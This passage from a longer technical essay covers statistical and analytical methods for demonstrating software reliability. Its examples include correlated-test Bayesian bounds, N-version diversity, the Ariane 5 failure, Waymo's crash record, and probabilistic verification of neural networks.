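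Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters: x, the pfd, and λ, here the probability that a failure follows immediately after another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of passing n tests is then

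(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

With moderate clustering, testing still works but needs more tests. To support a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6,000 tests when λ is 0.5 and about 30,000 when it is 0.9, against 2,995 for independent tests. At λ = 1 the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the whole series provides no more information than one test. A system with a pfd of x then has a 1 − x chance of passing a series of any length, so one with a pfd slightly worse than 0.0001 would have almost a 99.99% chance of passing.

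Nobody expects correlation to be perfect, but an assessor may be unable to rule it out. Salako and Zhao therefore ask how confident an assessor should be if the assessor gives, say, a 5% prior probability to positive correlation of unknown strength. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior distribution among those that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the target at first rises much as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero.

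This follows from the formula, although it seems absurd. Any program with a pfd above zero becomes less likely to pass every test as the series grows, unless its results are perfectly correlated. After enough successes, perfect correlation is the best explanation left, and it is compatible with a pfd worse than the target. The fall happens however small the prior probability of positive correlation, unless the assessor also gives some probability to the program having no faults. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect.

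Doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without failure of a system that cannot be fault-free. Their 99% bound is 0.000047 if the tests are independent, and 0.1 in a case where the assessor doubts it. A few failures can strengthen the argument, because perfectly correlated tests would either all pass or all fail. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each failure means much more testing is needed.

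These are worst cases, and an assessor who can rule out very strong correlation doesn't have to accept them. Salako and Zhao cite earlier work by Chen and Mills in which mild positive correlation gave bounds close to the independent ones. In practice, their result is useful as a warning about long runs of success. They suggest checking whether the test cases were too easy or the oracle was missing failures, since either would produce the same record as a perfectly correlated system. Running more tests of the same kind would not expose either problem.

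### When a test fails

Once a program fails, the developers repair it, and the repaired program is a new version. Littlewood and Wright considered whether, if one demand failed during a test, it would be enough to fix the fault and start the same test again. They took up the question during discussions about a reactor's software protection system. The electricity company had offered, separately from the licensing process, to show a pfd of 0.001 by running 5,000 simulated demands without failure.

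A restart is less strict than it looks. The regulator gives no credit for the successes before the failure, but it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor development or of a system that is too complex. Unlimited restarts also guarantee a pass eventually. A program with a pfd of exactly 0.001 that nobody ever repaired would have a 1% chance of passing at each attempt, so it would probably pass at least once in 69 attempts.

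Littlewood and Wright propose keeping all the evidence, including the failures. They begin with the flat prior and calculate how many demands the program must have faced in total, given the number of failures so far, to support 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is no more than 0.001.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
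| 3 | 10,041 |
| 5 | 13,104 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

The length of the next test is the total in the table minus the demands already run. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired program needs another 5,635 demands without failure, which is more than the original test. If it comes on the first demand, the program needs another 6,634. The next test is shorter than the original only if the failure comes after demand 2,033, and a failure on the last demand leaves 2,033 to run. Simply repeating the original test is therefore too lenient after an early failure and stricter than necessary after a late one. A program that keeps failing may never pass, which seems right.

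The old failure still counts against the new version under this rule, so the developers get no credit for the repair. But the rule assumes that the repair did no harm, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that allowing for bad fixes would require further modelling assumptions. A cautious regulator could ignore all the earlier successes and also demand the longer test.

### A billion hours

Statistical testing is practical for a pfd of 0.001. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers put the software protection system of the Sizewell B reactor through 5,000 simulated demands to support that figure. Testing is impractical for the airliner flight control target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that target with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on a single copy. One billion hours, or about 114,000 years, would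 support it with only 63% confidence. Airliner fleets can accumulate that much flying time, but only after regulators have let them fly.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the same case by calculating how long testers would wait for a failure. If a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. Stopping at the first failure would also leave a high risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. In Butler and Finelli's example of a test with tolerable error rates, testing continues until the third failure, which takes 342 years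 even with 10,000 copies.

Such requirements have spread beyond aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no higher than 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require 3 billion failure-free demands, which would take 95 years at one simulated demand per second.

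### Learning from the failures along the way

Developers usually test a program, fix what fails and test again, and the times between failures tend to get longer. Reliability growth models fit a curve to these times to estimate how reliable the latest version is, without starting a new test from zero. They can work well when the reliability being estimated is modest and the tests resemble actual use. No single model is accurate for every program, so analysts compare the predictions of several with the failures that follow.

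The command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993 gives an idea of the cost:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

By the 130th failure, total test time was 70 times the program's mean time to failure, three times the ratio at the 40th failure. This is one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently found the same pattern in their own work. They attribute it to a lack of information until the program has run for a very long time, rather than to a fault in the models.

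Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing developers would need to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour if a growth model's trend continued that far. They used an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input over six versions. On a log-linear trend, the developers would have to remove about 17 faults, and finding the last one would take around 22 billion test cases. Even for a very slow program that handles one input a minute, running those cases 1,000 times faster than real operation would take 42 years.

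Their results for five other programs ranged from 19 to 66 years. For more typical programs, which handle 10,000 to 100,000 inputs an hour, the times run to tens or hundreds of thousands of years. These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume the trend continues that far, which nobody could check.

### Faster tests

Computers have become much faster since 1991, and a program that can run on an emulator can be tested for far more hours. A thousand machines, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours of operation in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ in 1993. How much anyone can show by testing depends on the system and the budget.

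But as the number of tests grows, doubts about the simulator and the oracle begin to matter more than the statistics. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the simulator never produces some situation in which the program fails. Tests on that simulator provide no evidence about this possibility, whether they cover a million hours or a trillion. An assessor might accept this doubt for a target of 0.001, but it is far larger than the risk that tests for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour are meant to exclude.

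Mechanical engineers can also speed up a test by loading a part more heavily than it will ever be loaded in service. If it survives, they can infer that it will last under normal loads, because more load does more damage in a fairly predictable way. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such relationship. The boiler controller fails at 90 degrees but works at 91 and at 200, so a successful test at 200 degrees is no evidence that it will work at 90.

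### Sampling the dangerous demands more often

Testers could use importance sampling to learn more from each test instead of running more tests. They draw demands from a distribution Q′ in which suspect demands are more common than in the real profile Q. They then weight each failure by Q(t) / Q′(t), so a failure on a demand that is ten times too common in the test counts as a tenth of a failure. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the pfd, and it can be far more precise if Q′ concentrates on the failure regions.

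However, the testers would need a good idea of where the failure regions are to choose Q′ well, and if they knew that, the developers would fix the faults. When no test fails, there are no failures to weight. A program that fails equally often in every class of demand has the same chance of passing 3,000 tests however the testers divide them among the classes. So unless the testers know something more about the program, no division can support a better bound than sampling in proportion to use.

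Analysis can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If it has established that the program can fail only in a class that makes up 1% of demands, 29 failure-free tests of that class would support an overall pfd of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. Without the analysis, that would take 2,995 failure-free tests across all demands. Confidence about the other 99% of demands would come entirely from the analysis.

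### Several versions of one program

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Developers try to do the same for software by having separate teams write versions from one specification and taking a majority vote on the answer. A system with three versions fails when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on a share p of inputs, and the failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3p². Butler and Finelli put p at one in a million, which testing could establish, and get 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one input per second. Without independence, their upper limit for the same system is about 10⁻² per hour, a million times higher.

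In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence would allow that the researchers rejected it at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result. The teams sometimes made similar mistakes, but versions can fail together even without shared mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

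Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never on an easy one. Each version then has a pfd of 0.001. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

Diverse versions still help, and in this example the pair is ten times better than either version alone, but it is hard to measure how much they help in a given system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The true rate would be over 300 times higher. To detect the joint failures, they would have to test the combined system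 for as long as they would test a single program.

Butler and Finelli conclude that developers must either accept requirements that testing can confirm or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Designers can sometimes take the first option if they don't rely on the software alone. At Sizewell B, a hardwired secondary system with a target of 10⁻⁴ backs up the software system, which has a target of 10⁻³. The product of the two targets is 10⁻⁷, the pfd that Littlewood and Strigini cite as the requirement for the reactor's whole protection system. Multiplying the targets is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

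## Evidence from operation

A product in service meets the actual operational profile, whereas testers have to estimate it and a simulator produces only the situations its builders thought of. A large fleet also accumulates operating hours faster than a test laboratory can.

The confidence bounds used for test results also apply to a service record if four conditions hold: the exposure (the number of demands, hours or miles) is known, users or instruments report every failure, the version stays the same, and the way it is used stays the same. Often nobody controls all four in the field, whereas testers do in a laboratory.

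Even the exposure can be uncertain. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. A supervisor may have prevented some failures, so supervised miles cannot count as failure-free driving by the software alone. US federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles driven, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a 2026 article by IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund. The crash reports alone are therefore not enough to calculate a rate.

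Unreported failures distort a service record in the same way that failures missed by a test oracle distort test results. If a program has run for a million hours with no reported failures, it may be reliable, or users may have restarted it whenever it failed without reporting the failure.

### Software that is "proven in use"

Developers often want to put an existing program, such as an operating system, into a safety-related product. They may not know how it was built, but they may have years of service records. Annex D of part 7 of IEC 61508 gives "initial guidelines" for judging such software statistically from its operating history. It treats demands as independent trials with a constant chance of failure, and continuous operation as a Poisson process.

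Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, according to the formulas for failure-free tests.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply want to "put in the numbers" and declare their software good enough for a given safety level. The paper describes a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system, more than twice what the target of 10⁻⁷ requires at 99% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood do not accept that the system meets the target, because the client has not shown that the formula applies.

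The difficulty is deciding what counts as one trial. An operating system keeps state from the moment it starts, so its behaviour may depend on every input since then and on the timing of those inputs. One trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and hardly any two runs are alike. Even a restart may not make the next run independent of the last. The Linux kernel, for instance, is designed to leave part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply random numbers, so some data from the previous run remains.

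Ladkin and Littlewood also require future inputs to have a distribution identical to that of past ones, and insist that "similar" is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's records would usually leave the mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If the combination occasionally arises in the client's application, the program will fail there, even though the supplier's and client's input distributions otherwise match.

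Hidden dependencies can have the same effect. The developers of one moderately critical application assured its assessors that they had carefully avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of service in places with good reception would not have revealed the dependence.

The mathematics requires only that future inputs come from the same distribution as those in the operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood go too far when they write that exactly the same inputs must occur again. Bishop and Povyakalo's approximation shows that a modest mismatch between known classes of demand may weaken the bound only modestly, but it gives no bound for a class that never occurred in the record, such as the maintenance mode.

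Some systems satisfy the conditions, including certain reactor protection systems that reset to the same initial state after every demand. A developer can also exclude runs that began in another state, as long as the system recognises every such run. Failure detection still has to be perfect, including for failures that other failures have masked.

### Old software in a new rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference software, which calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity from gyroscope and accelerometer readings, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, both inertial units shut down, and the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

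*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss of the rocket to a routine that aligned the inertial reference units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late. Running the routine after lift-off served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it that way for commonality. The routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The software then shut down its processor, which made sense for a random hardware fault with a healthy backup available. But the backup ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

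The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the probability of entering the failure region was zero, but on Ariane 5's trajectory it was one. Another 10,000 successful Ariane 4 flights would have tightened the bound on Ariane 4's failure probability but provided no evidence about this fault on Ariane 5.

The project had several chances to find the fault. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow and protected four of them, but left this one unprotected because they thought it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because the engineers regarded the units as already qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated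 the units.

After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory faithfully reproduced the failure. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed it beforehand. The engineers needed very few tests to find this fault, but they had to use the new flight profile.

### How many miles without a death?

Self-driving cars are the most familiar product for which people want to use operational evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths and a constant rate, the distance for 95% confidence is

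ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) = 2.9957 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to complete 275 million miles. Even if the cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have only a 55% chance of completing that distance without a death.

Measuring the rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it within 20% at 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' rate.

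These distances looked too long for a test programme to cover. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since come close to the smaller one, 275 million miles, in commercial service. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total was 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, a fleet starting from zero would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 8.8 billion in about 43 years.

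### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes differences and percentages, which readers can use to calculate approximate totals.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 80% |
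| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 78% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 87% |

The last column uses the highest Waymo rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence and treats the human rate as exact. The statistical uncertainty about injuries is small. Errors in the human rate matter more, because many minor crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes, which are 32% of all injury crashes according to a federal estimate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

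The record does not establish at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than the national average, nor does it suggest that they are more deadly. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) confirms that the company still has too few miles to do so. Any fatal crashes must be among the roughly three serious ones in the table. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the national death rate. The bound is 1.75 if one was fatal and 2.86 if all three were. The comparison is rough, because the national average counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

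In one study, Waymo's researchers looked for evidence about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo says that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many crashes that humans cause. But every case began with a human failure, so the study could not reveal situations that people handle easily and the software does not.

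Independent researchers have confirmed part of the injury result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026) reports that the insurers' institute compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in four cities and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For all crashes that a person would normally report to police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans. To make the comparison, the researchers had to judge which of 736 reported crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept 22%.

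Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also analyzed crashes over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect that automatic emergency braking accounts for most of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study that it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. If those figures hold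 up, newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Empty cars account for some of the drop in injury crashes. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there is nobody inside to injure on those miles. But airbags inflate with or without passengers, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

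### From city streets to freeways

The average reduction of 82% varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15 against an expected 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against an expected 169). On a road with no intersections, cyclists or pedestrians, the situations in which the cars do best would rarely arise, so there is no reason to expect the same average there.

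Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because there is too little mileage on them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless freeway service after what it called "recurring incursions" into restricted areas. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that one car drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. According to a recall notice reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 11 closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November, and none led to a collision or an injury.

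The good record on city streets provided little evidence about closed freeway lanes. Counting freeway crashes would not have revealed the problem either, because none of the 11 incidents was a crash. An operator who wants early warning has to define failure more broadly than "injury" and detect every case.

### Does the evidence survive an update?

The 271.3 million miles combine all the driving Waymo's cars have done without a human driver, across successive versions of software and hardware. Waymo says that dividing the data would leave too little for statistical comparison. The 4,488 vehicles in the recall ran two generations of the system. After a car lost sight of a police officer's hand signal and drove into a collision, Waymo sent a correction to the fleet between mid-September and early November.

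Data pooled across versions show how much harm the service has prevented so far, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with the latest version. The difference between the company's March and June totals implies about 27 injury crashes in the latest quarter, against roughly 161 expected with human drivers. One version in use for three months could therefore accumulate enough miles to show a clear reduction in injuries. For deaths, 50.7 million miles without a death would give a 95% upper bound on the death rate of 5.9 per 100 million miles, over five times the human average.

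Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each new release and uses crash data to check that process afterwards. Assessors of other products often reason more informally that the old version worked well and the new one is an improvement, so the new one will work at least as well. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao put this argument into Bayesian form in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (2020). The assessor states a probability that the new system is at least as good as the old one and combines it with the old system's operating record.

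The simplest version needs no distributions. If the old pfd is at most b, and the new version is no worse, then the new pfd is also at most b. Hence

P(new pfd ≤ b) ≥ P(old pfd ≤ b) − P(new version is worse).

An assessor who is 95% sure that the old version's pfd is below a given bound, and 95% sure that the update did not increase it, can be at least 90% sure that the new version's pfd is below the same bound. Both probabilities must take the old version's operating record into account, though. A good record can increase the doubt about the update, because a very reliable version leaves more room for a change to make things worse.

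Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities before the old version has faced any demands, and it then handles 3,000 without failure.

| Old pfd | New version | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No worse | 45% | 4% |
| 0.00001 | No worse | 45% | 79% |
| 0.00001 | Worse | 10% | 17% |

The record raises the probability that the new version has a pfd of at most 0.00001 from 45% to 79%. It also raises the probability that the update made things worse, from 10% to 17%. Even unlimited failure-free service of the old version could not raise the 79% above 82%, because any record of the old version is equally likely under the last two rows. To exceed 82%, the assessor needs evidence about the update itself or a record of the new version in use.

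In a 2021 sequel, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended the method to changes of environment as well as of system, with examples from vehicles and nuclear plants. Evidence from before the change helped substantially in only some of the examples. Similar-sounding beliefs about improvement sometimes supported very different claims, so an assessor has to say more than that the new version is "better".

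### People are exposed before the evidence exists

Operational evidence raises an ethical problem, because measuring how often a product kills people requires exposing people to the risk of being killed. Some of them, such as pedestrians near driverless cars, have not agreed to take part.

The usual reply is staged deployment, in which the operator starts with a small fleet, on easy routes or with a human ready to take over, and expands only as the operating record justifies it. Littlewood and Strigini suggested something similar in 2011, writing that less stringent requirements could apply to some systems at the start of their operational life. They wanted this treated openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody would have to overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

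An operator relying on statistics alone can expand only slowly. After t miles without a fatal failure, the 95% upper bound on the fatal failure rate is 3/t per mile. At that rate, the next m miles would bring 3m/t fatal failures on average, so an operator who doubles the total mileage accepts up to three on average. To keep that average to 0.1, each stage could add no more than a thirtieth of the miles already driven, and a tenfold increase in total mileage would take about 70 stages. An assessor with good reason to think there may be no fatal fault can allow faster growth.

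Operators can also learn from minor failures, which are more common and less harmful, but only if these are a reliable guide to serious ones. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had about 61. Waymo's ratio is imprecise because it is based on only three serious crashes. The difference favours Waymo, but it suggests that the human ratio can't be used to predict driverless deaths from driverless injuries.

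Delaying release also has risks. Waymo cites RAND simulations in which releasing cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more casualties than waiting years until they were much safer. The argument is strong for injuries, where Waymo's record shows a large improvement. For deaths, it assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer, and they haven't yet driven enough miles to establish that.

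Staging also requires that each stage resemble the next and that the operator be able to return to an earlier one. When Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways, it continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Operators of a reactor protection system have far fewer chances to learn this way. If the system faces two demands a year, ten years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that its probability of failure on demand is below about 0.14, and the first failure could be catastrophic.

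## When analysis does help to estimate a failure rate

Several published methods produce something that looks like a failure rate from a count of faults, a map of a failure region, the history of a development method or the output of a bug-finding tool. If any of them works from analysis alone, Kläs and colleagues are wrong to hold that construction and analysis produce no evidence about how often residual faults activate.

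### A count of faults and a number of hours

A count of faults alone does not determine a failure rate, but in 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield noticed that operating time limits how much the surviving faults can add to it. Developers will probably find a fault early and fix it if it causes failures often, whereas a fault that rarely causes them may survive for years.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and the developers remove it perfectly the first time it does so. It survives t hours with probability e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

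r × e^(−rt).

The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rt)e^(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t. The contribution is therefore never more than 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, whatever the fault's rate. After 10,000 hours the limit is 0.000037 per hour:

| Rate of the fault, per hour | Chance of surviving 10,000 hours | Expected contribution afterwards, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
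| 0.0001 | 36.8% | 0.000037 |
| 0.00001 | 90.5% | 0.000009 |
| 0.000001 | 99.0% | 0.000001 |

A program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t hours. With ten faults and 10,000 hours, that is 10 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00037 per hour. This is an average over all the ways the 10,000 hours could have gone, not a confidence bound. If a large fault happens to survive those hours, the true rate is higher.

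The derivation assumes that the program's use stays the same, that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged, and that developers fix every fault perfectly at its first failure. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when these assumptions fail. If developers need d failures to diagnose a fault, the bound is d times as high. If a repair at hour s introduces a new fault, that fault can contribute up to 1/(e(t − s)) to the failure rate at hour t. A bad fix at hour 9,000 could therefore contribute 0.00037 per hour at hour 10,000, as much as the limit for all ten original faults together. The gap between the new fault's limit and an original fault's limit shrinks with further use, as long as the developers stop making bad fixes. If the program is used in a new way, as with Ariane 5's trajectory, only the hours since that change count for faults that only the new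 use can activate.

An assessor also has to supply N. In *Prediction of Undetected Faults in Safety-Critical Software*, Sundell, Torkar and colleagues report that some safety engineers consider one fault per 1,000 lines world class, and that a study funded by the British defence ministry put the software of the C130J transport aircraft at 1.4 safety-critical faults per 1,000 lines. At one fault per 1,000 lines, a program of 10,000 lines would have ten faults. These densities come from faults found in other programs, so an assessor who uses them is already relying on a track record.

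Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure data. In the PODS experiment, researchers tested three versions of a program against each other and found 31 distinct faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty correction. In one generation of telephone switching equipment, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum that the bound predicted. The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible rate for every fault. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound on the failure rate is too high by a factor of about 4. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound for faults whose rates follow a log-normal distribution,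 which they argue arises naturally from the structure of programs.

In the 1996 comparisons, N was always based on faults already found, not on an estimate made in advance. For PODS, N was the 31 faults found, and for the other data it was the number of known faults plus about 50%. The results are therefore better evidence for the formula than for anyone's ability to apply it to a new product.

A fault count lets an assessor infer more from operating time, but the bound still requires long exposure. Even if an assessor knew that a program had at most one fault, bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 368 million hours, or about 42,000 years on a single copy. With no operating time, N/(et) is infinite, so the fault count alone puts no limit on the failure rate.

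### A known failure region and a known profile

Suppose a program takes a 16-bit number as input, so there are 65,536 possible inputs, and an analyst has shown that it fails on exactly three of them. If the profile is known, the analyst can calculate the pfd without running any tests. If every input is equally likely, the pfd is 3/65,536, or about 0.000046.

Now suppose that half of all demands use one of 100 common values, each equally likely, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 65,436 values.

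| Profile | Failing values | pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any three | 0.000046 |
| Skewed | Three rare values | 0.000023 |
| Skewed | Three common values | 0.015 |

The code and the analysis are the same in each row, but the highest pfd is about 650 times the lowest.

Sundell and colleagues call the share of the input space that causes failures the "failure density". They sample inputs uniformly when they test because an operational profile can change, for instance when an air force sends an aircraft overseas. That is a fair argument for testing widely, but the failure density cannot replace the pfd. A user with the skewed profile and three common failing values would see over 300 times as many failures as expected from the failure density.

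Probabilistic symbolic execution automates this kind of calculation. The analysis tool runs the program with symbols in place of values and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. In the boiler controller, with x as the reading, the program cuts the burner when x > 90 and leaves it lit when x ≤ 90. Leaving it lit is wrong when x ≥ 90. The only whole number that meets both of the last two conditions is 90, so the tool counts one failing input, and the profile gives its probability. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, warn that this counting takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large software.

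A partial analysis can still give an upper bound on the pfd. If the tool has shown that the program is correct on the paths taken by 99.9% of demands in the profile, the pfd is at most 0.001, even if every unexplored path fails.

For ordinary code, few people would calculate the probability of a failure region they had found, because they could fix the fault instead. The calculation is more useful for neural networks, where retraining to remove one failure may cause others. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output has some property, given a probability distribution of its inputs. The property might be a safety condition, or a fairness condition such as giving favourable decisions equally often to two groups.

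The algorithm divides the input space into regions and calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs for each region. If the range is entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, that region is settled. Otherwise the algorithm splits the region and repeats the calculation. Suppose that after the first round it has shown that the network is right on 98% of the profile and wrong on 0.5%, with 1.5% undecided. The pfd is then between 0.005 and 0.02. If further splitting shows that the network is right on another 1.3% and wrong on another 0.1%, the pfd is between 0.006 and 0.007.

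On various benchmarks from earlier research, Boetius and colleagues reduced the time needed from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. They also proved that the bounds are always correct and that, under mild restrictions, the algorithm eventually settles the question. This can take a long time because, in the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions, while halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image gives about 10²³⁶.

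Two other obstacles would remain even with faster computers. To analyse the component that looks for stop signs, an analyst would need a formula for the probability of every image a car's camera might take, and another for whether an image contains a stop sign. If anyone could write the second formula, the car would not need the neural network. The method therefore suits networks with a few well-understood inputs, such as speeds and distances, far better than networks that process images or text.

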